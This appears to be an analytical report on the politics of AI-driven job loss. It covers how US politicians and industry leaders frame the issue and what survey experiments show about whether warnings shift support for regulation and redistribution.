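Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million jobs comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee. The staff asked ChatGPT to predict which tasks in the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions AI and automation could perform. From those predictions, they estimated that companies could replace that many jobs over ten years, including those of 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses. The staff acknowledged ChatGPT's limitations, wrote that no one knows exactly what will happen and called the result one potential future.

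The estimate is also a weak forecast because employers may not dismiss 64% of accountants even if software can do 64% of an accountant's work. They may buy more accounting because it costs less, keep people to check the software, or take much longer than ten years to reorganise.

Senator Bernie Sanders blames the owners of the technology more than the technology itself. In a statement from his office, he accused "oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades" of rushing to replace workers. His staff's proposals reflect this view and include a robot tax, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, at least 20% of large companies' stock for their workers, and the right of workers to elect at least 45% of company boards. Several other proposals, such as banning stock buybacks and bringing back traditional pensions, have little to do with AI. Like the parties in the parliamentary study, Sanders tied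 AI to an existing programme.

House Democrats have used similar language. In August 2026, Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced a bill to protect workers from the threat of mass unemployment, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026).

Other Democrats combine the warning about job loss with the frame of an international AI race. Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary under President Biden, supports a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. In a collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), she argued that the country cannot leave workers behind if it wants to win the global AI competition. She also runs RAISE US, a retraining organisation she founded with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican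 governor of Indiana. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and counts Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners. Raimondo told Boak that unemployment could rise to a level that destabilises American democracy, which is as severe a warning as Sanders's, but her organisation works with the companies that Sanders wants to tax.

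Direct compensation is rare here too. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes one exception, a bill by the Democratic senator Ron Wyden that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

### Hawley and the populist right

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that AI's efficiency would also mean "millions of Americans out of work" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. This is almost certainly the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that Sanders's staff also cited a month later. Prominent critics on the left and the right appear to have relied on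 the same warning from inside the industry.

The two senators frame the warning differently. Hawley frames it in terms of religion and nationhood. He accused AI's promoters of wanting to transcend the human condition and of concentrating power in a small elite, and contrasted this with an America founded on the worth of the common man. The concrete rules in the extracts, such as age checks for chatbots, concerned children rather than jobs.

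By June 2026 Hawley's proposals also covered work. In a speech to the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, he said that AI's supporters want to replace every job they can, called for workers to have rights over AI in the workplace, and backed a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers (Axios, *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*, 2026). Few right-wing politicians in the parliamentary study proposed deployment restrictions like these. Earlier that month, Hawley had told fellow Republicans to choose between being the party of the boardroom and the party of the worker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

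After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to back a pause on new data centers, Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But opposition to data centers is weak evidence of worry about AI replacing workers, because critics mostly complain about electricity bills, pollution and noise. Some also say the centers bring fewer jobs than companies promised.

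Hawley's position shows that a Republican can adopt the job-loss frame while keeping the party's traditional themes of faith, family and nation. His example doesn't establish how many Republicans agree with him, and Trump, who leads the party, has taken nearly the opposite position.

### Trump, Sacks and the race with China

At a White House event in May 2026, Trump said AI would probably take jobs, "maybe a little bit", but would create a lot of them, and he boasted of leading China in AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs*, 2026). In August he wrote that communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor", and that China was delighted with the opposition to them (Washington Examiner, *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*). Both times, Trump paired an opportunity frame with a race frame, presenting opposition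 to AI as giving up jobs and helping a rival.

David Sacks, who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave more detailed arguments in a long August 2025 post, which Lichtenberg (2025) summarised in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Sacks said predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work. He reasoned that AI models need people to supply context, write prompts, check the output and repeat the process until the output is useful, so people would lose their jobs to others who use AI better rather than to AI itself. This argument depends on the limits of models in mid-2025, so it gets weaker as models need less supervision.

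Sacks later focused more on explaining why people were worried. In November 2025, he attributed distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). Near the end of his time in the role, he told technology executives and lawmakers that slowing AI would damage economic growth (Fortune, 2026). In these later arguments, he did not address whether AI will replace workers.

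Other officials have directly reassured the public about jobs. Keith Sonderling, the deputy labor secretary, said AI can create new high-paying jobs (Sonderling, 2025, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in August 2026 that many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because it sounds better in the press. *特朗普科技顾问：部分企业以 AI 为借口实施裁员* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, also reports that Business Insider had counted 17 companies that cited AI when they cut staff, including Uber and Block. Kratsios's explanation is plausible for some of them, since investors may reward a company that seems to be automating, but the count alone can't show which layoffs AI caused.

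Both Republicans and Democrats have used the race frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America must beat China by innovating faster, without European-style rules. It also quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, calling innovation the country's "north star" in 2023. Democrats held the presidency at the time, so Schumer's remark fits the finding that governing parties sound more optimistic, though one quotation is weak evidence.

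*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition with hostile countries. Some also cited China as an example of regulation that America should avoid.

### The industry contradicts itself

AI companies have made both alarming and reassuring forecasts about jobs. In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. A year earlier, Elon Musk had said that probably none of us would have a job. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff quoted both statements as evidence.

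By 2026 other leaders were rejecting predictions of mass job loss from AI. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on an essay by David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has predicted that building data centers will require hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). The trade association TechNet promotes research in which firms that invest heavily in AI hire more people. Even if Huang is right about construction, the people who gain those jobs would be different from any who lose work in call centers or law firms.

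Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In 2014 he warned of a "new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. More recently he has stressed that people will find new things to do, and has called executives who predict job losses tone-deaf. *AI's big messaging pivot*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith on Noahpinion, collects these statements. Smith suggests the change may have come because AI had become unpopular, politicians were discussing nationalisation, and OpenAI could present itself as friendlier to workers than its competitor Anthropic. But Smith notes that Altman was predicting new kinds of work as early as 2024, before much of this pressure, so the change is partly in emphasis.

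The companies in this argument have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centers, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. A warning like Amodei's may also help a company by suggesting that its product is powerful, although Smith thinks Anthropic is sincerely urging governments to strengthen the welfare state. Smith points out that people who think society can choose whether to build AI may still take the warning as a threat.

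A conservative think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, tested some of these descriptions on voters without naming the speakers. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 44% agreed with a statement by Hawley that AI works against the working man and installs a powerful elite. Only 35% agreed with Sacks that the government should clear away red tape to help AI companies win, and 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, that developing AI is a moral obligation. The institute, which campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws, chose the quotations. The quotations also differ in more than their view of jobs, so the results can't show that more voters agreed with Hawley because of how he described workers.

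### What do news outlets emphasise?

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to comparing coverage by political leaning. The researchers collected online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the harms of AI in each article and sort them into seven categories. For the United States, they analysed 7,893 articles from 69 outlets and used the website Media Bias Fact Check's ratings of each outlet's political leaning.

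Job loss falls under "socioeconomic and environmental risks", a category that appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets, 36.7% from left-wing outlets and 40.2% from center-right outlets, the highest figure. Right-wing outlets paid more attention to misuse (43.1% of articles) and discrimination (36.1%), and often complained that AI systems were "woke" or biased against conservatives. Like the radical right in parliament, they connected AI to a grievance they already had.

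These figures are a poor guide to coverage of jobs. The category also includes inequality, cultural effects and environmental damage, so an article about a data center's water use counts the same as one about layoffs. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the articles. Across all six countries, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, because many pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls. The study period also ended before Trump returned to office and before Sanders and Hawley gave the warnings described above, so partisan coverage may look quite different now.

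Older studies have reached different conclusions. A 2018 British study cited by Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets emphasised automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy. A later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, left-leaning newspapers focus on fairness and inequality, while center-right ones emphasize competitiveness and national leadership. But the review cites a study comparing *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, neither of which is center-right, so the summary needs checking against the original study.

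Research on leading newspapers describes their general tone better than their politics. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* and found that articles on generative AI most often discussed its societal and economic effects. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three prominent American dailies, found that coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with AI's present uses than its speculative future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its own developers or sellers. If the same holds for stories about jobs, how threatening AI seems to readers may depend on whether the journalist interviewed a company or a union.

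## Do warnings about AI job loss raise support for regulation?

Warnings about AI and jobs make people somewhat more likely to say that politicians should act. In an experiment with 11,418 people in three countries, a warning raised the share who said this by about 7 percentage points, from 64%. It had much less effect on which policies people chose, and about two months later the researchers could no longer detect an effect. Other experiments have found effects ranging from almost none to strong, partly because some described a threat to the whole economy and others a threat to people's own work.

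### Three statements by an invented politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. Before reading any message, respondents answered questions about AI and described in their own words how AI and automation were changing work. In the control group, 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. A language model sorted the descriptions into pessimistic (37%), balanced (23%), optimistic (11%) and "don't know" (29%).

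The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group of 3,304 people read nothing. The other groups had about 2,700 people each, and each read a different short statement by an invented politician:

- In the pessimistic statement, the politician warns that some occupations will become outdated, jobs will be scarcer, wages will fall and "tech tycoons" will take most of the benefits. The politician promises to protect workers from automation and AI.
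- In the optimistic statement, the politician predicts higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promises to promote AI and keep the country at the cutting edge.
- In the balanced statement, the politician calls the effects uncertain, lists both the gains and the losses, and promises to promote AI and protect workers at the same time.

Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, but could reread it. Each statement combines a forecast with a promise, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

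### How much did demand for action change?

Right after the statements, the researchers asked everyone a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. People then gave two reasons for their answer, and a language model sorted the reasons by theme.

| Change compared with the control group (points) | Pessimistic statement | Balanced statement | Optimistic statement |
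|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Gives a pro-market reason | No significant change | +2.9 | +8.3 |

About 71% of people who read the warning wanted intervention, compared with 64% of those who read nothing, so most of the support existed without the warning. The warning had more effect on the reasons people gave than on whether they wanted intervention, probably because many who already wanted it were now thinking about job losses.

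Many people probably read "intervene" in the question as "restrict". The politician in the optimistic statement also promised government action, in the form of policies to promote AI, but support fell. If people had taken "intervene" to mean any government action, the statement should have raised support.

That fall is less certain than the rise after the warning. Once the researchers adjusted for age, occupation and other characteristics, it had a p-value of 0.033, meaning a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 if the statement had no effect. A simpler test without the adjustments gave 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Battiston and colleagues write that all their main results on policy preferences hold in the simpler tests, but this one doesn't.

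The warning raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the change could be due to chance. The study's standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14 points for the gap between Italy and Germany, so the two countries probably responded differently, although the researchers describe their findings as similar across countries. The United States was the only country where the optimistic statement clearly lowered demand, by 5.7 points.

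### Did people want particular rules?

On the next screen, people chose the policies they preferred from a list of nine, with no limit on how many. The list included a robot tax, tax credits for innovation, education and training, and four policies the researchers grouped as redistribution: a minimum wage, a universal income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. The other two were breaking up big technology companies and stronger regulation of AI and social media, which the researchers combined as "constraints on big tech".

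The list had little for someone who wanted rules on replacing workers. The option for stronger regulation covered privacy, mass data collection and face recognition, and no option required notice of layoffs or testing of advanced AI. The robot tax was the option closest to the politician's warning.

Battiston and colleagues write in their results section that reading any of the three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, but in their discussion they write that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution or regulation of big tech. Their tables support the results section. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, support for constraints on big tech rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic statement, 2.4 after the optimistic one and 4.8 after the balanced one.

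The two accounts are easier to reconcile for job-loss warnings in particular. The pessimistic statement raised support for constraints on big tech no more than the optimistic one did, so the warning itself doesn't seem to have caused the increase. Perhaps reading anything about AI made people think about the subject for longer and tick more boxes. The researchers can't rule this out because the control group read nothing. Giving that group a neutral text about AI would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of reading.

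Support for the robot tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But neither group differed clearly from the control group. In the United States, the pessimistic statement raised support for the tax by 3.4 points, about half its effect on the general question, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Germany, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

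Support for innovation tax credits rose by 3.3 points after people read the optimistic statement and by 3.6 after they read the balanced one. The balanced statement also raised demand for intervention by politicians by 4 points. A politician who saw only that second result could easily mistake it for a rise in demand for restrictions.

The researchers suggest that their main results may understate the effect of political messages, because the effects were larger among careful readers. Among people who made few mistakes on questions about the statements, the warning raised demand for intervention by 8.9 points. But the control group had no statement to answer questions about, so this estimate compares careful readers with a control group that includes careless people too. Careful people may support more policies whatever they read. In the same comparison, even the optimistic statement appeared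 to raise support for redistribution by 5 points, which its content is unlikely to explain.

### Does politicising AI discourage people from taking part?

To test whether the statements would also move people to act, the researchers created three petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement, and asked people whether they would sign one. In the control group, 45% said they would, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

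Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation, which holds for two of their three statements. Willingness to sign any petition fell by 3 points after the optimistic statement, mainly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition, and by 3.5 points after the balanced statement, mainly because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. It did not change significantly after the pessimistic statement, with an estimated rise of 0.8 points and an interval from about −2 to about +3.

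The job-loss warning, the message most like those of Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, did not measurably reduce people's willingness to sign. The overall declines came mainly from the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the declines were between 1.4 and 3 points and could be due to chance.

The warning seems to have mobilised some people over 65. It raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points and to sign any petition by 6.7. The researchers looked at many groups, so a few differences would appear by chance, but the 7.7-point effect is about four times its standard error. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, so they were probably worried about other people's work.

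Almost 43% of the sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did so on the website. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not link these signatures to the statements people had read, so their conclusions about mobilisation depend on what people said they would do.

#### The claim about polarisation

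The researchers also conclude that the statements reduced polarisation. They measure it with an index:

polarisation = 4 × (share choosing the optimistic side) × (share choosing the pessimistic side)

The researchers' polarisation index is 1 when half the people choose each side and 0 when one side has no supporters. It fell by 0.037 after the optimistic statement and by 0.095 after the balanced one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. So by this measure, the job-loss warning did not reduce polarisation.

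The index can also fall when opinion becomes more one-sided rather than more moderate. It is 0.64 if 40% of people choose each side, but 0.28 if 10% choose the optimistic side and 70% the pessimistic one, even though 80% hold a strong position in both cases. The index also does not measure the gap between political parties, which is what people usually mean when they call an issue polarised.

Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why politicians say so little about AI. They found that AI and automation barely featured in party leaders' Facebook posts or the main parties' election programmes. They argue that parties look for issues that divide the public, and that AI isn't one of them. But an opposition politician could read the results differently, because warning about job loss raised demand for action by almost 7 points and didn't clearly reduce willingness to sign. Since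 the survey, several American politicians have begun giving such warnings, which suggests that they don't expect to lose by it.

### Who changed their minds?

People tended to change their views when a statement contradicted what they already believed. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. The falls in willingness to sign a petition came from people with no clear prior view. Perhaps a message that includes the benefits of AI leaves undecided people less sure that a petition is needed.

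A warning may have little effect on people who already expect layoffs. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, then looked at the effects on their views about taxes and handouts. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. If warnings work mainly by surprising people, they should become less effective as more of the public comes to expect job losses.

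The statements did not make people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs within five years. If anything, people became slightly more optimistic about their prospects. The warning therefore seems to have raised demand for action through concern about society as a whole rather than fear for people's own jobs.

Battiston and colleagues also found no significant differences between people on the left, in the centre and on the right. This fits the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where ideology made no difference either. These results might seem to show that a warning about AI and jobs can win over voters of every party.

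But the invented politician had no party. When asked whether the survey seemed politically oriented, 84% of people said no, and the rest were evenly split between seeing it as left-leaning and right-leaning. The experiment therefore tests the content of the messages without a party cue, and it can't show how Republicans would react to the same warning from Sanders.

### How long did the effects last?

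About two months after the experiment, between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the participants again. They found no statistically significant differences between the four groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. The p-value for demand for intervention was 0.80, so differences at least as large as those observed would be common if the statements had no lasting effect.

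The follow-up was too small to rule out a weak lasting effect. If the four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 750 people, and the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about 5 points. A lasting effect of 6.7 points would probably have shown up, but one of 2 points could easily have been missed. The follow-up also covered only opinions about policy, so it is unknown whether the changes in willingness to sign petitions lasted.

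Between the two surveys, Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, which may have pushed a short statement about AI out of people's minds. A real campaign would also have to compete with events like these. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the effects of messages that bring an issue to mind fade faster than the effects of messages that give people new information. The experiment exposed people to each message only once, while candidates can repeat a warning for months, which may make its effect last longer.

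### Why did other experiments get different results?

An experiment from May 2024 used longer messages and also found that a warning raised support for regulation. Researchers compared 877 Americans who read a mock news article about the risks of AI, 829 who read one about its benefits, and 1,330 who read only a short definition of AI. Each article was just over 400 words and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

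People who read the article about AI's risks rated its likely effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life 0.80 points lower than the control group did. They also rated federal regulation of AI as more important, but by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no significant effect on support for regulation. Both articles changed people's expectations of AI much more than their support for regulation. Because the articles covered several subjects, it is unclear how much of the 0.21-point increase came from the warning about jobs rather than the passages on surveillance or medical errors.

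The length and detail of a message probably matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, tested single-sentence messages, one about AI solving the world's problems and one about it disrupting lives and perhaps ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% among people who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

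#### Facts and forecasts

Messages about AI and jobs can reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on work, which reduced their worries about jobs and inequality. Most people had seen digital technology as a major threat to employment, and the research they read was less pessimistic. As in the experiment with the invented politician, the response depended on what people already believed. So an accurate account of the evidence and a politician's warning can move opinion in opposite directions.

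Alarming forecasts may also change people's beliefs without changing the policies they want. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 US adults forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a basic income. The forecasts came without a proposed remedy, whereas the invented politician's warning included a promise to protect workers. That may be one reason the warning had a clearer effect on demand for action.

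#### The whole economy or one's own work

The results also differ because some researchers brought the threat closer to people's own jobs. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected both kinds of news to raise support for regulation compared with a placebo group, and to raise it most when the news was about the reader's own kind of work. On average, people responded only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, as Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

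One explanation is that readers need to know something about AI to see how the news applies to their own work. An accountant who knows that AI can reconcile accounts may see the news as a threat, while one who doesn't may not think it concerns them. By contrast, Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by knowledge of AI. The politician in their study spoke about jobs in general, so readers didn't need to work out whether the warning applied to them. People choose how much to learn about technology, though, so those who know more may differ in other ways, such as education, that affect their response.

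Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Their manuscript, *What If You See It?*, is unpublished, but Battiston and colleagues summarise it. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for traditional redistribution. A general warning raised demand for some kind of intervention without clearly raising support for a robot tax, whereas watching software do their own work seems to have led people to support more specific remedies.

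In a 2022 study by Gallego and colleagues, information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating people who lose out. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes this result and Baobao Zhang's 2022 experiments, in which information about the risk of automation changed people's beliefs but not their policy preferences. Zhang found no effect even when the information was about people's own jobs. So a threat to one's own work doesn't always raise support for restrictions, and seeing the software perform a task may persuade people more than reading about a risk.

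#### Using AI can have the opposite effect

Direct experience of AI doesn't always make people want restrictions either. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age adults in Britain to complete three work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

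People who used ChatGPT did not think their jobs were at greater risk. They became more positive about AI and less supportive of government limits on its use. They also became more favourable to progressive social policy, which the researchers attribute to concern for other workers. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account when most British people had not used it, so the participants may have been unusually comfortable with it.

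The kind of task probably explains much of the difference from the videos. Help with an email can make a worker faster without replacing the main work of the job, whereas the videos showed a machine doing that main work. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, and their results fit this explanation. Among those who used AI at work, the more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and other tasks that were often central to their jobs. Nearly half of the less fearful group used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful group.

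Workers who used AI for ten more hours a week also rated their chance of losing their job to AI within two years 3.2 points higher, even when compared with workers of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupational group. AI use may not cause this fear, since people who use AI a lot may have jobs that are easier to automate. The survey also didn't ask about regulation, and people who fear losing their jobs don't necessarily want more rules. But if people do become more worried as AI takes over the main part of their work, the British result from 2023 may no longer hold, because AI can now do many more of the tasks that define a job.

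#### When people hear good news too

There is some evidence that opponents of regulation can lower support for it with optimistic messages about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta found that a positive message about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI adoption. The optimistic statement about jobs had a similar effect, lowering demand for intervention and raising support for tax credits. However, the positive article from May 2024 did not lower support for regulation.

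The balanced statement, which includes both the warning and the reply, is the closest these experiments come to a debate about jobs. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the warning alone. This suggests that a reply about productivity and new jobs weakens a warning without cancelling it. In a real debate, though, the reply would come from a rival politician rather than the same one, and voters would know each politician's party.

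## Do warnings about AI job loss raise support for redistribution?

Warnings that machines will take jobs usually do little to raise support for redistribution. In surveys, people who fear losing their job to a machine are more likely to want generous benefits. But in experiments, people randomly chosen to see such a warning mostly want the same policies as people who don't see it. The main exception is an American experiment in which some workers learned that their own risk might be much higher than they had thought. Most of this research concerns robots and software from before ChatGPT, and the few studies of newer AI have conflicting results.

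### Why people at risk might want redistribution

Economists often treat unemployment benefits as a kind of insurance. Suppose a scheme pays people who lose their job half their salary for a year, and costs every worker $1,000 a year in tax. A worker who earns $40,000 and has a 2% chance of losing the job each year would get back an average of $400 a year, so the scheme is a bad deal. If the chance is 10%, the average rises to $2,000, and the scheme is a good deal. A warning that raises a worker's estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% should therefore turn that worker from an opponent of the scheme into a supporter.

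A warning about AI job loss may fail to raise support for redistribution because it doesn't make people feel less secure, or because they feel less secure but don't want more protection.

Cross-national surveys mostly fit the theory. Several studies, including Thewissen and Rueda (2019), found that people facing more risk from technology want more redistribution. In a review of this work, Haslberger and colleagues report that most studies link technological risk to support for benefits or redistribution, but only a handful link it to support for training. Basic income seems to be an exception. According to *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024), Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) found no link between technological risk and support for basic income.

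Fear of losing a job to automation can be strongly linked to support for redistribution. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. Among those who had received no other information, workers who saw no risk favoured an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job favoured a rate of about a third. But fear may not cause this preference. Golin and Rauh point out that people who find it hard to adapt may fear automation more and also want a larger welfare state.

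### Experiments from before ChatGPT

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed people newspaper-style stories about job losses at a manufacturing company and varied the cause. Ladreit (2022) reports in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that the story attributing the losses to automation had relatively small effects on demand for both transfers and trade protection. Baobao Zhang's experiments changed people's beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted on redistribution, immigration and trade.

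Ladreit then tested whether it matters that automation is the cause. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read an article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce. The control group's article gave no reason for the layoffs, while a second group's article said the company would automate part of its production. A third group read the automation article after learning that the United States ranks among the countries with the most effective governments.

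Naming automation had almost no effect. Support for retraining and financial help for laid-off workers changed by 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 either side. A change of 0.08 would move the average person from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile. Support for taxing and regulating firms showed no clear change either, nor did support for tariffs and limits on immigration.

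This is good evidence that people respond to layoffs caused by robots much as they do to other layoffs. It's weaker evidence that warnings about layoffs don't raise support for redistribution, because the control group read about layoffs too. About three-quarters of that group supported financial help, which also left limited room for an increase.

Magistro and colleagues ran a larger experiment in March 2022, with 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. One group read a news story in which a factory worker predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A second group read that new technology would create some jobs, destroy others and perhaps lower prices. A third group saw four tables with numbers for jobs, wages and prices.

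Support for all eight policies, including social spending, a basic income and a tax on automation, was about the same in the three groups. Retraining was the most popular policy in each group. Since every group read about automation, the experiment can't show whether a warning raises support compared with no message. It does suggest that opponents won't easily reduce support for redistribution by answering a warning with news of cheaper products and new jobs.

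#### When workers learn about their own risk

Golin and Rauh found a clearer effect. They surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at about 35%. Half then received no information, while the other half saw their own guess next to the average guess of workers in similar jobs from a 2020 survey. The researchers told some of this second group that the figure came from people like them, and others that it came from expert economists at Oxford.

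The effect depended on how much worse the number was than the worker's own guess. For each 100 points of difference, support on a combined measure of redistributive policies rose by 0.22 standard deviations, so a more typical difference of 20 points raised it by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Workers who saw a number at least 50 points above their guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher than workers who saw no number. Numbers better than the worker's guess had no systematic effect on this measure. The source of the number didn't clearly matter either.

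Workers who got very bad news raised their preferred monthly basic income payment by 77 log points, roughly a doubling. But this measure is very sensitive to people who start at zero. The result would be the same if 11 in every 100 workers went from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else changed their mind.

The effect on support for unemployment benefits was inconclusive, both for how long benefits should last and for how much pay they should replace. This fits poorly with the insurance theory, since unemployment benefits are the policy that most directly protects people who lose a job. But very bad news made workers about 9 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union. So the workers seem to have wanted more security in general, including help in keeping their jobs.

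These results may also explain why other experiments found so little effect. On average, the number workers saw was only 2.4 points higher than their own guess, because some had underestimated their risk and others had overestimated it. A politician could shift average support nationally only by persuading most people that their risk is much higher than they think. Even that may not work, since Zhang found no effect from telling people about the risk to their own jobs.

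### Does newer AI change the picture?

In their British experiment with ChatGPT, Haslberger and colleagues also asked whether the government should be responsible for providing training for everyone who wants it, a reasonable standard of living for unemployed people, and a job for everyone who wants one. Among people who used ChatGPT, support for training rose clearly. Support for the other two rose only slightly, and those increases could be due to chance. Training transfers no income, so these results are weak evidence about support for redistribution.

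The effect also differed between men and women. Support for unemployed people rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and fell by about the same amount among women. The researchers attribute the small overall rise to the over-representation of men among people who already had ChatGPT accounts. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the rise might have disappeared.

The researchers suggest that concern for other workers explains this, which is plausible, but none of their questions measured such concern directly. They had preregistered a different prediction, that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs, but it did not increase that fear.

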